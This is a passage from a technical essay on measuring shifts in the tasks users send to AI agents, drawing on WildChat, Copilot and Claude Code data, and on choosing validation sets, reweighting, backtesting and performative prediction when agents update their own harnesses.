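Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a set of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. WildChat resembles Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means identical) between WildChat's mix of intents and Copilot's was 0.34 for Copilot's least active users and 0.26 for its most active. Programming accounts for 14.5% of conversations even among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1%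 among Copilot's. The researchers dropped everything from September 2024 onwards because many later records look like automated traffic, with identical templates for translation or for extracting names from text.

Requests in the two datasets also shifted in different directions. In WildChat, text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% over almost a year and a half, which alone implies a distance of at least 0.325. Information gathering halved in WildChat, from 22.7% to 11.3%, but grew by half in Copilot. A team without its own records therefore can't assume that its users' requests are changing in the same way as those in a public dataset. WildChat's user-level results are less certain than Copilot's because the researchers had to identify users by scrambled internet addresses, which several people can share.

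### Comparing texts without categories

Developers can compare the texts of requests directly, without choosing categories. A language model converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. MAUVE, originally a measure for judging machine-written text, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how often requests from each period fall into each cluster. The score runs from 0 for very different collections to 1 for matching ones. MAUVE can detect a new kind of request that doesn't have a category yet.

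Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used MAUVE to compare English WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, divided by time, type of user and place. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, which shows how much difference to expect from chance. Samples averaged 0.54 across periods, 0.61 across user groups and 0.05 across places.

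To test whether the shifts mattered, the study created 192 pairs of training and test conditions and fine-tuned 81 models, three base models on each of 27 training sets. Fine-tuning means further training on examples, here prompts with responses from OpenAI's models. Each model answered prompts from a different period, user group or place than its training data. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether these answers were better than those from the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts.

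The models trained on other data lost 73% of these comparisons on average. Seegmiller and Preum call this a 73% performance drop, which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in success. An answer can lose a comparison and still be usable. If one agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and another on 91%, a strict judge could prefer the second agent's answers most of the time.

The loss rate also varied widely around the average, depending on what separated the data. When only time did, the older model lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied 16%. Leaving out ties, it lost about 54%, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. Losses tended to grow modestly with the gap in time. When the data came from different user groups or places, the models lost 87% and 88% of comparisons, respectively, and won no more than 2%.

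Part of this difference comes from the design. In the comparisons over time, the newer model's training data also covered the older periods, so the two models had learned from similar material. In the other comparisons, the training sets came from different groups or places. The result still casts doubt on MAUVE as a warning signal. User groups looked slightly more alike than periods did (0.61 against 0.54), yet the models lost about twice as often. In one case, with training prompts from Tokyo and test prompts from California, MAUVE was 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the models lost 77% of comparisons.

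A MAUVE score also doesn't show what has changed. Seegmiller and Preum had to read 90 pairs of prompts themselves to find that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more instructions about format. The score can fall when users phrase the same job differently. It doesn't change when a company adopts a new refund policy, because customers ask the same questions as before. Unlike a distance between well-chosen categories, the score has no known relation to the largest possible change in an agent's success rate. Developers can use a drop in the score as a reason to read a sample of recent requests, but they can't use it to calculate a safety margin.

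### How fast agents' tasks change

Both studies use chat data from 2023 and 2024, before most people worked with agents. More recent evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. These rises add up to 17 points, so the distance over six months is about 0.17 or more.

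Tasks within the categories also changed. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimates are coarse, but their average rose by 27% overall and by about 32% for fixing code. An old set of bug fixes would therefore be too easy even if developers weighted it correctly. This is the variation within categories that ζ is meant to cover.

The longest tasks changed even more. According to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A random sample of 500 stretches would more likely than not contain no stretches above the 99.9th percentile, so a validation set of that size could miss the change.

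The tasks of Anthropic's own staff shifted faster. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and studied its internal use of Claude Code. According to published notes on the study, new features rose from 14.3% of tasks in February 2025 to 36.9% in August, so the distance between the two months is at least 0.226. The longest chain of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. If mostly the same people used the tool in both months, their habits were much less stable than those of Copilot's users. However, staff who build the agent aren't typical users.

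Short cycles can be as large as these trends. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) finds that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Cowork is an agent for office tasks. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.

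| Requests compared | Periods | Categories | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | March 2023 to August 2024 | 9 intents | at least 0.325 |
| Bing Copilot, new users | April to September 2024 | 9 intents | at least 0.168 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic staff | February to August 2025 | types of coding task | at least 0.226 |
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | 9 kinds of work | about 0.17 or more |
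| Claude chat and Cowork | weekdays and weekends | personal or other use | almost 0.15 |

The distances depend on the categories, so they can't be used to rank the products by how fast they changed. But they show that a distance of 0.15 or more within half a year is realistic. In the support-agent example, a distance of 0.17 could move the measured gain by up to 3.4 points. If the shift were steady, it would use up the safety margin of 0.0875 in about three months.

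The evidence on agents comes from one company and is mostly about programming, whereas most deployed agents do other office work. Comparing an older public collection of coding sessions with a newer one wouldn't isolate change over time, because the collections also differ in their users and products.

### Changes that only look like new demand

Measured shares can also change because the company changed its classifier. In the JetBrains study, pairs of language models disagreed on 24% of labels on average, so a team that switches from one such model to another between two periods could get different labels for about a quarter of its messages. Many of these changes would cancel out, but if none did, they would create a distance of 0.24 with no change in what users wanted.

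A classifier that makes the same mistakes in both periods instead makes a real shift look smaller. If it mislabels 10% of each of two task types as the other, a real shift of 15 percentage points between them looks like 12. This error is less of a problem because developers can estimate its size from a sample labelled by people. The safest course is to label old and new records in a single run with the same classifier. If the company has already deleted the old records, it can run the old and new classifiers on the same requests for a few weeks and measure how much the share of each task type differs between them.

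Changes in the product are harder to separate from changes in demand. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that the ten most common work tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026. People may have found more varied uses for the chatbot, but coding was also moving to Claude Code, which splits a job into many smaller calls to the model. Anthropic's classifier labels these calls as separate tasks, so a programming job that used to be one conversation can show up under several headings. The developers of such an agent should count finished jobs, because the number of calls depends on the harness and can change with every update.

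Whether this shift matters depends on which agent the validation set is for. If programmers leave the chat service, its developers receive fewer coding requests and should reduce the weight of coding in their tests. For a company that offers both products, total demand for coding may not have changed. The fall in bug fixing in Claude Code calls for the same caution, because Anthropic's figures exclude sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of activity. If users handed routine fixes to automated runs, the measured share would fall even though the agent was fixing as much code as before. Better models may also leave fewer bugs to fix, in which case the change is real but the agent has helped to cause it.

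Even the form of a request depends on the product. In the June edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt, although the underlying requests are similar. If users switched between these products, conversation lengths would change drastically. That would justify changing the form of the test tasks, but it wouldn't show that people want different articles.

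Sampling dates can also distort the comparison. Earlier editions of the Economic Index used seven-day samples, while the June edition samples continuously. Developers can avoid the effect of the weekly cycle by comparing whole weeks, but a given week may still fall in tax season or a school holiday. To separate a trend from a yearly cycle, they need records from the same season in at least two years, and few agents have been in use that long without major changes to the product.

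## Estimating the next period's tasks from past ones

Suppose disputed charges made up 5%, 8% and 11% of the online shop's requests in the last three months. Next month, their share could reach 14% if the rise continues, stay at 11% if a faulty payment update caused the rise and has now reached every customer, or drop back to 5% if the shop has fixed the fault. The records fit all three outcomes, so to choose among them, developers need an assumption about how requests change that they can't get from the records alone.

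Even knowing exactly what users will ask would not be enough to predict how well an agent will do. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that having all the old inputs with their correct labels, and all the new inputs without labels, doesn't determine a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs unless some assumption about the shift also determines the new labels. The same is true of the shop. Suppose twice as many customers write that their parcel hasn't arrived. Their messages could be identical whether deliveries are merely slow or a courier has lost a lorryload of parcels. A tracking update is still the right answer if deliveries are slow, but an agent that sends one will fail if the parcels are lost, because the right answer is then a refund.

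Developers who skip the theory and use a method because it has worked so far are still assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for future shifts, as *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out. The paper refers readers to David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher who asked what justifies any inference from past to future, and doesn't pursue the problem further. Developers can't solve it either, but they can often judge whether a particular assumption is plausible for their own users.

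### How much history to use

The simplest assumption is that next week's tasks will resemble those of recent weeks. Developers must then decide how many weeks to include. Suppose a team can score 100 tasks a week and believes the mix of tasks changes by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 a week. It wants to predict an agent's pass rate next week from its average over the last k weeks.

Last week's tasks are at most 0.01 away from next week's, those from the week before at most 0.02, and so on. The tasks in a window of k weeks are therefore at most 0.01 × (k + 1)/2 away on average. If the agent's success rate on each task stays the same, the shift changes the pass rate by at most that much. With 100 tasks from each week, the standard error for a pass rate of 50% is 0.5/√(100k).

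| Window | Largest effect of the shift | Standard error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 3 weeks | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| 16 weeks | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

Three weeks is the best choice here. Extending the window to 16 weeks reduces the standard error by 1.6 percentage points but adds 6.5 points of possible shift. A longer history can make the estimate worse because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of weeks, while the possible shift grows in proportion to it. (The sum adds a worst case to a typical error, so it is useful for ranking windows but isn't a confidence limit.)

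More data brings the error ever closer to zero when the mix of tasks is stable, but not when it keeps changing. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024), if there are m categories and the mix can move by up to Δ from one request to the next, the best achievable error is of the order (mΔ)^(1/3), however far back the records go.

The best window depends on how fast the task mix shifts and how many tasks the team can score each week. If the mix moved by at most 0.001 a week, the best window would be about 14 weeks, and the sum would fall to 0.021. If the mix could still move by up to 0.01 a week but the team could score 1,000 tasks a week, the best window would be last week alone.

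The best window also depends on what the team wants to estimate. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) compare two models by choosing a window for the difference between their scores, because the difference can be more stable than either score. In the support-agent example, the candidate's gains and losses on the four task types span 20 points, so a shift of 0.01 in the task mix changes the overall difference by at most 0.2 points. If the two versions get different results on one task in five, the best window is about eight weeks. The sum is then 2.5 points, which still exceeds the candidate's measured gain of 1.75.

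In practice, nobody knows the maximum shift in advance, but Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, show how to choose a window without it. Their algorithm starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the sample until the longer sample differs from the shorter one by more than chance would explain. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. That factor can be large, since their proof multiplies the chance error by 21. For a team with a few hundred tasks, the procedure is therefore more useful than the guarantee.

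Han and colleagues tested a similar method on real data. In one experiment, they estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among 118,883 machine-learning preprints, using five papers a week to choose among candidate estimates. The error was lowest when they used the last 64 weeks to choose, and almost four times as high when they used one week. In another experiment, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly, and the best fixed window was four months. Their method, which chooses the window itself, came within 3% of the lowest error for apartments but was about 40% above it for preprints. That extra error is reasonable when the right window is unknown, since a badly chosen window added much more.

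These methods estimate the current mix, and the next period may differ from it in a predictable way. A window that ends in November can't show the shop's December rush, however well the team chooses its length. Han and colleagues suggest adding seasons and trends to their method next. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) treat time as an input, so that a learner can find a pattern in the changes and apply it to later dates. They prove that this works under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, and that learning without regard to time can fail. Their experiments use synthetic data and simple image tasks. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025), which builds on their framework, adds that methods designed to adapt to past changes often fail to anticipate even simple, predictable ones.

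If the task mix is seasonal, a team can estimate this December's mix from last December's, assuming the pattern repeats. Extending a trend is riskier. For example, bug fixing fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions in six months, and a straight line through those figures would reach zero about eight months later.

### Reweighting towards an expected mix

With a single window, the team uses the same weeks to estimate how often each type of task occurs and how well the agents do on it. But labelling a request by type takes much less work than scoring an agent on it. If the success rates for each type are stable, the team can take them from a year of scored tasks, and take each type's share of tasks from last month's labels or from a forecast.

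To combine the two, developers give each task a weight equal to the future share of its type divided by the past share:

w(t) = p(t) / q(t)

In the four-type example, the weights are 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 for order status, 1 for address changes, 1 for returns and 0.20/0.05 = 4 for disputed charges. With these weights, the old results give the correct answer for the future mix, a loss of 1.25 points instead of a gain of 1.75.

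Unequal weights make the result less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision:

effective size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Of 400 tasks drawn from the past mix, about 20 are disputed charges. The weights add up to 400 and their squares add up to 598, so the effective size is 400²/598, or about 268. As with the rare debugging tasks earlier, the best remedy is to collect more of the heavily weighted type. Adding 60 disputed charges and adjusting the weights to match would raise the effective size to about 447.

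The loss is often small but can be severe. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies the formula to 120 weighted comparisons of language models. The median comparison kept 90% of its effective sample, while the worst kept 14%. Developers should calculate this percentage before relying on a reweighted score.

Garg and colleagues state that reweighting by inputs is valid when the right answer to a given request stays the same and every kind of future request already occurs in the past data. A new refund policy violates the first condition, and a new product can violate the second.

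A team also has to estimate the future share of each kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted for a few typical uses alongside the plain average, but this requires data on how often each kind of task occurs in those uses. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) estimates the weights from the text of the prompts. It fits one statistical model to the prompts of an existing coding benchmark and another to the new prompts, then reweights the old results to predict a language model's score on the new ones. A team could apply this method to last week's requests without answer keys, but it would still have to assume that next month's requests will be similar.

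Developers often don't need an exact forecast. If disputed charges grow at the expense of order-status requests, the support agent's candidate remains an improvement until disputed charges reach 13.75% of requests. In the three futures at the start of this section, the candidate gains 1.75 points if disputed charges fall to 5% and 0.55 points if they stay at 11%, and loses 0.05 points if they reach 14%. Developers therefore only need to judge whether the share is likely to go much above 14%, which the shop's payments team may well know.

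### Types of task nobody has sent yet

Reweighting can't add task types that never occurred, but developers can estimate what share of future tasks will be of unseen types. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. If 60 types occur exactly once in a sample of 1,000 tasks, about 6% of the next tasks should be of types not in the sample.

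This works because a task removed from the sample can stand in for the next request. If each of the 1,000 tasks is removed in turn, only the 60 whose type occurs once have a type that is missing from the other 999, so 6% of the removals produce a new type. The method needs fine categories, such as combinations of a request, a product and a tool. With four broad types, no type would occur only once and the estimate would be zero.

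The support agent's developers could use the 6% figure to check their decision. If the candidate gains 1.75 points on the other 94% of tasks, it stays ahead overall unless it is more than about 27 points worse on the unseen types (0.94 × 1.75 / 0.06 = 27.4). They may consider such a loss unlikely, but they haven't measured the candidate's performance on those types.

The imaginary trial is fair only if the removed task resembles the next request and is independent of the rest of the sample. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) show in *Just Wing It* that the estimate can be far too low when requests come in runs. In their example, each task has probability p of being a fresh draw from a very long list of types, and otherwise repeats the previous task's type. If p is 5%, the estimate averages at most 5%, although at least 75% of fresh draws would be of unseen types. The estimate is so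 low because, with so much repetition, hardly any type occurs only once. An agent's logs have the same problem if users send several similar requests in one session.

Pananjady and colleagues solve this by removing a task's neighbours along with the task, then checking whether its type occurs in what remains. For an agent, the natural equivalent is removing the whole session. This method still requires a stable long-run mix of tasks. Suppose the shop launches a warranty plan, and questions about it make up 10% of next month's requests. Even if nothing else changes, the share of unseen types rises from 6% to 0.9 × 6% + 10% = 15.4%, and no count of past requests could have predicted the warranty questions. Estimates can also fail when the mix is stable. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share has a small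 relative error for every possible fixed mix, however large the sample.

### Planning for the worst mix

Developers who can't forecast the mix can assume a limit on how far it will move and evaluate the candidate on the least favourable mix within that limit. This is called distributionally robust evaluation. The support agent's safety margin of 0.0875 is based on the same idea. The developers would adopt the candidate with a limit of 0.05, because it gains at least 0.75 points, but reject it with a limit of 0.10, because it could lose 0.25 points.

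However, this rule rejects many real improvements. With a limit of 0.15, a candidate whose results span 20 points needs a measured gain of more than 3 points. Suppose that 15 in every 100 requests move from one type to another. Disputed charges make up only 5% of past requests and can't lose that many, which leaves nine possible moves. The rule would reject the candidate even if it ended up better than the current agent in six of them and worse only in the three that add to disputed charges. This caution makes sense if a bad update would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, but a team that applies the rule to every small change will adopt very few.

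The rule becomes stricter for an agent that modifies itself many times. Cai and colleagues prove that under their validation rule, the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up if the task distribution stays fixed. If the distribution changes, they subtract the cumulative total variation distance from the sum of those gains. At 0.01 a week, this distance reaches 0.26 after half a year, or 26 percentage points of success rate, which is more than most series of updates could guarantee. Shifts in the distribution that later reverse also count, because the distances accumulate.

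Developers can reject fewer improvements by ruling out mixes they consider implausible. Suppose that in three years of records, order status never fell below 40% of the shop's requests and disputed charges never exceeded 12%. Within those limits, the candidate's worst result is a gain of 0.40 × 5 − 0.12 × 15 = 0.2 points, so it passes. This assumes that the next period will stay within the historical range, which is a weaker assumption than a particular mix but would fail if, for example, the shop changed its payment provider.

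### Tasks written for the future

The shop's staff know about the warranty plan months before any customer asks about it. They can write test tasks for it, such as a claim that arrives a day late or a customer who has lost the receipt. Expert-written scenarios are the only direct way to test an agent on something that has been planned but hasn't happened yet. A language model can generate synthetic tasks much more cheaply and write hundreds of variations of each scenario.

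But neither kind has a measured frequency. If a team generates 500 warranty questions and 50 returns, the ten-to-one ratio reflects the team's settings, not customer demand. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, warns that deliberately constructed failures have the same problem, because they show how an agent copes with a failure but not how often ordinary users would run into it.

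Experts tend to write tasks for the cases they can think of, while synthetic tasks are likely to inherit the biases of the examples used to generate them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes such a bias in a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers. New problems modelled on the exam would probably have the same flaw. Of the benchmarks in the review, 47.5% use synthetic examples to increase their size, while only 17.1% use random or stratified sampling.

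It is therefore best to keep invented tasks out of the main average and calculate how common they would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the candidate is 10 points worse on the warranty tasks and 1.75 points better on everything else. It is still the better choice if warranty questions make up less than about 15% of requests (1.75/11.75). The sales team can probably say whether their share will stay below that. But with only 30 warranty tasks, the standard error of the 10-point loss is about 8 points, so the developers should write more tasks before they rely on that estimate.

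### Testing the method on past periods

Developers can backtest any of these methods by applying it as of an earlier date and checking how well it predicts what came next. Suppose a team has stored a year of tasks and kept two old versions of its agent. It builds a validation set from January's tasks, using only what it knew at the end of January, and records which version does better. It then runs both versions on the tasks from each later month and counts how often the January winner loses. It repeats this for each later starting month. Twelve months give 66 pairs of an earlier and a later month, and the error rate for each gap between months shows how quickly the validation set goes out of date.

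Seegmiller and Preum used a similar layout to compare models over time, with 64 combinations of a training cut-off and a later test month. They varied the models' training data, whereas a team testing its validation set would keep the two agent versions fixed and vary the tasks. Both versions should predate the later months, because otherwise the developers may have tuned one of them on the tasks that are supposed to represent the future.

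The team also has to run both versions afresh on the later tasks, because replaying stored logs with the new version's decisions inserted and everything else unchanged can mispredict the outcome. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* reports an experiment in which swapping a component changed 61–94% of the agent's subsequent actions. Only 3% of the replayed states remained valid, and the replay mispredicted every outcome that mattered for success. Old environments are hard to rebuild, so the team should save what each task needs when it arrives.

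Some backtest errors are due to chance. If one version is truly 1.75 points better, and the two get different results on one task in five, the worse version will win about 35% of the time in a month with 100 tasks, even with no shift. To measure this background rate, the team can split each month's tasks at random into two sets and count how often the sets have different winners. If the winners of same-sized sets differ in 30% of cases within a month and in 40% of cases between months half a year apart, only the difference between those rates is evidence of a shift. The team should also record how many points each wrong choice would have lost, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal versions does little harm.

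A year of data gives only a rough estimate of how often the method picks the wrong version. If it picks wrongly in two of the 11 pairs of neighbouring months, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%, and that range assumes the pairs are independent, which they aren't. Adding more pairs of old agent versions would help, although they would all be tested on the same twelve months of demand.

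Studies in other fields have found that testing models in time order can change which one performs best. *TabReD* (2024) compares models that make predictions from tables of data, and finds that their ranking and the gaps between them change when the test data come from a later period instead of a random sample. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that predict how widely posts or papers spread. On one dataset, a different model performs best when the test follows the order of events. On three others, the best model stays the same but second and third place change. In *Time to Split* (2025), the rankings of recommendation systems depend on how the data are split and which later purchases or clicks are used for testing, though on two of the datasets the rankings stay stable whichever purchases or clicks are used.

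The result of a backtest also depends on its starting date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests models that predict clicks on advertisements and scores how well they tell clicks from non-clicks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From one starting date, three models scored about 0.014 higher on a random split than on the nearest future day. From another, the difference was less than 0.001 for all three. A team that backtested only from the second date would have concluded that time order hardly mattered.

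There is less evidence for agents. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, study an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. They split 574 past runs of its benchmark by date, used the earlier runs to develop ways of testing on fewer questions, and checked these on the later runs. With 200 questions, 38.5% of the full benchmark, the best method predicted the full score to within about one percentage point on average. This is a proper time-ordered test on a changing agent, but the method predicts only the score on the company's benchmark. To learn whether that benchmark predicts success on users' later requests, a team could score the agent on a fresh sample of requests each month.

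A backtest also assumes that future shifts will resemble those in the records. Almost any method would look good over twelve uneventful months. The team should therefore mark the months with a product launch, a policy change or a seasonal rush and count the errors in those months separately, even if there are only two or three.

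## Allowing for changes in demand caused by the agent's own update

A backtest runs two old versions of an agent on the same later tasks. But users sent those tasks to whichever version was in use at the time, and they might have sent different ones to the other version. Similarly, forecasts based on past requests allow for shifts with outside causes, such as the December rush, but not for changes that the update itself may cause in what people ask for.

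Users may hand over harder work once they see that the agent can handle it. They may also stop sending tasks it fails at, which distorts the validation set before anyone proposes an update. Suppose the shop's support agent resolves 20% of disputed charges and 80% of everything else. With disputed charges at 5% of requests, its pass rate is 77%. If most of these customers learn to phone instead and the share drops to 1%, the pass rate rises to 79.4%, although the agent hasn't changed. A candidate that resolves 70% of disputed charges would gain only 0.5 points on the recent records, but 2.5 points if the customers came back.

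Some people respond strategically to an update. If a candidate agent grants refunds more readily, a few customers may learn which story gets them a refund and repeat it. The validation set contains hardly any such claims because they didn't work on the current agent.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a forecast of clear roads attracts enough drivers to cause a jam. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this feedback invalidated economic forecasts altogether. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), three other scholars replied that a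 forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it.

Machine learning normally looks for the model with the smallest average error on one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If D(θ) is the distribution that results from using model θ, they judge the model by its performative risk:

performative risk(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

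An agent's performative risk is its failure rate on the tasks users send while it is deployed. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. Neither property implies the other.

The support agent can illustrate the difference. In these invented figures, the current version asks follow-up questions and the candidate acts at once.

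| Version | Success on complete messages | Success on incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 90% | 80% |
| Acts at once | 95% | 60% |

Customers have learned what the current version will ask, so 90% of their messages are complete. On this mix the candidate scores 91.5% and the current version 89%, so the developers adopt the candidate. It never asks for anything, and customers gradually stop including the details. Once only half of the messages are complete, the candidate scores 77.5%, while the old version would score 85%. The developers switch back, customers relearn the habit, and the cycle repeats. Neither version is stable, because customers adapt to each one in a way that makes the other score higher. The version that asks questions is still optimal, because it has the higher score once customers have adapted to it. The developers chose the better version for the recorded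 tasks each time, even though adopting the candidate eventually lowered the score from 89% to 77.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a small change to the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. Harness edits don't obviously meet these conditions, because a harness consists of text and code, and one new line can change how customers write.

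The theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better decision. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that it even covers adversarial attacks, which change a model's output by altering its input as little as possible.

### A limit on the cost of the response

Cai and colleagues apply this idea to agents that modify their own harness. They assume that demand settles into a particular task distribution under each agent. This distribution may also depend on outside conditions at the time, but not on the order of earlier updates. In practice, that history may matter, because a customer whom an earlier version let down may not come back when a new one could help.

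The gain after users respond is the candidate's score on the tasks it attracts, minus the current agent's score on the tasks it receives now. This difference has two parts. One is the gain on current tasks, which a validation set can estimate. The other is the change in the candidate's own score when its tasks change from the current ones to those it attracts. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so this second part can't be larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions. Corollary 14 of the paper follows:

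gain after the response ≥ gain on current tasks − total variation distance

When the update itself changes demand, each agent faces its own tasks, so the score can fall even if the candidate is better at every type of task. Both agents face the same new tasks if the shift has outside causes, and then only the differences between the agents matter.

Suppose 80% of an office agent's tasks are simple and 20% are hard, and a candidate does better on both.

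| Version | Simple tasks | Hard tasks | Average, 80/20 mix | Average, 70/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 88% | 28% | 76% | 70% |
| Candidate | 90% | 40% | 80% | 75% |

The candidate raises the pass rate on current tasks by 4 points, from 76% to 80%. After its release, users trust it with harder work, and 10% of demand moves from simple tasks, which it solves 90% of the time, to hard ones, which it solves 40% of the time. This shift lowers the pass rate by 0.10 × 50 = 5 points, to 75%, which is 1 point lower than before the update.

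The corollary guarantees only that the change is no worse than 4 − 10 = −6 points. As with the earlier bound, knowing the range of success rates tightens the limit. The candidate's rates span 50 points, so the limit becomes 4 − 0.10 × 50 = −1 point, which equals the actual change in this example.

### When users gain and the pass rate falls

The candidate is still the better agent in this example. It solves 75% of tasks on the new mix, while the current agent would solve only 70%. Users may also be getting more done. Suppose they used to send 800 simple tasks and 200 hard ones a week. After the release, they send the same 800 simple tasks and 343 hard ones, some of which they previously did by hand or left undone. This gives the 70/30 mix. Completed tasks rise from 760 to 857 a week, and failures rise from 240 to 286. If all tasks are equally valuable, users are better off unless a failure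 harms them more than about twice as much as a success helps them.

Choosing by performative risk would nevertheless favour the current agent, because it fails on 24% of the tasks users give it, while the candidate fails on 25% of the tasks users would give it. Performative risk is a sensible measure for a bank that wants accurate predictions, but a poor one for an agent whose users decide what to delegate. If a self-modifying agent always kept the harness with the highest pass rate on the tasks that harness attracts, it could end up with one that discourages users from delegating hard tasks.

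Developers should compare both versions of the agent on the same tasks, once with the mix of tasks from before the update and once with the mix from after it. To find out whether users are better off, they need to follow a fixed group of users and add up the value of the completed work, minus the cost of failures and of the users' time. The total should include work that users do without the agent. Ideally, developers assign versions to users at random.

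Even then, people's choice of tasks can distort the result. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it studied how AI tools affect software developers' productivity, because the developers influenced which tasks entered the study (METR, 2026). It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants follow the instructions.

### Why earlier records can't supply the distance

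To use the corollary before adopting a candidate, developers need a limit on the distance between the current tasks and those the candidate would attract. Nobody has observed the second set of tasks, because the candidate isn't in use yet. Records of requests to earlier versions could come from customers who would never notice the update or from customers who would respond by sending twice as many hard requests. Requests collected after adoption show the response, but too late for that decision. They help with the next one, so Cai and colleagues' procedure collects a new sample after every adopted change.

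Past updates are a rough guide at best, because users may notice the next change more than earlier ones, and a before-and-after comparison also includes shifts that the update didn't cause. The corollary guarantees that a 4-point gain survives only if the distance stays below 0.04. With four types of task and 95% confidence, developers would need about 13,900 requests from each period just to reduce the comparison's error limit to 0.04.

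Developers can sometimes set the limit from what they know about their users instead. If a company sends every insurance form to its agent automatically, users can't respond by choosing other forms, and the distance should be close to zero. The shop could use its phone records. Suppose its agent gets 1,000 requests a month, of which 50 are disputed charges, while staff handle another 60 disputes by phone. Even if a better agent attracted all 60, disputed charges would make up 110 of 1,060 requests, or 10.4%. The distance would be 0.054, so any candidate that gains more than 5.4 points on current tasks would still perform better than the current agent after the change in demand. This assumes that the update doesn't attract new customers or encourage false claims. If developers can't set such a limit, they can first release the candidate to a small share of users and observe how their requests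 change.

### Improvements that reverse after release

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly propose and adopt changes to themselves. It compares each proposed change's gain on a test that takes few resources to run with its gain after release, when each version faces conditions created by its own use. Improvement Fidelity is the extent to which the two gains have the same sign and rank the proposals in the same order. The measure covers only changes that the agent actually proposes.

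This restriction matters because a test can be accurate on average and still be wrong about those changes. In the proof, the true scores of several versions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the test gives two neighbouring versions each other's scores. With 100 versions, the average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent always proposes replacing the better of those two versions with the worse one, every update passes the test and makes the agent worse.

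The paper distinguishes three levels of response. At the direct level, the candidate runs in the world as it was under the current version, which is much like testing it on past tasks. At the actor level, the environment reacts to the candidate, as nearby traffic does when a car changes lanes. At the strategic level, other agents also adapt their behaviour.

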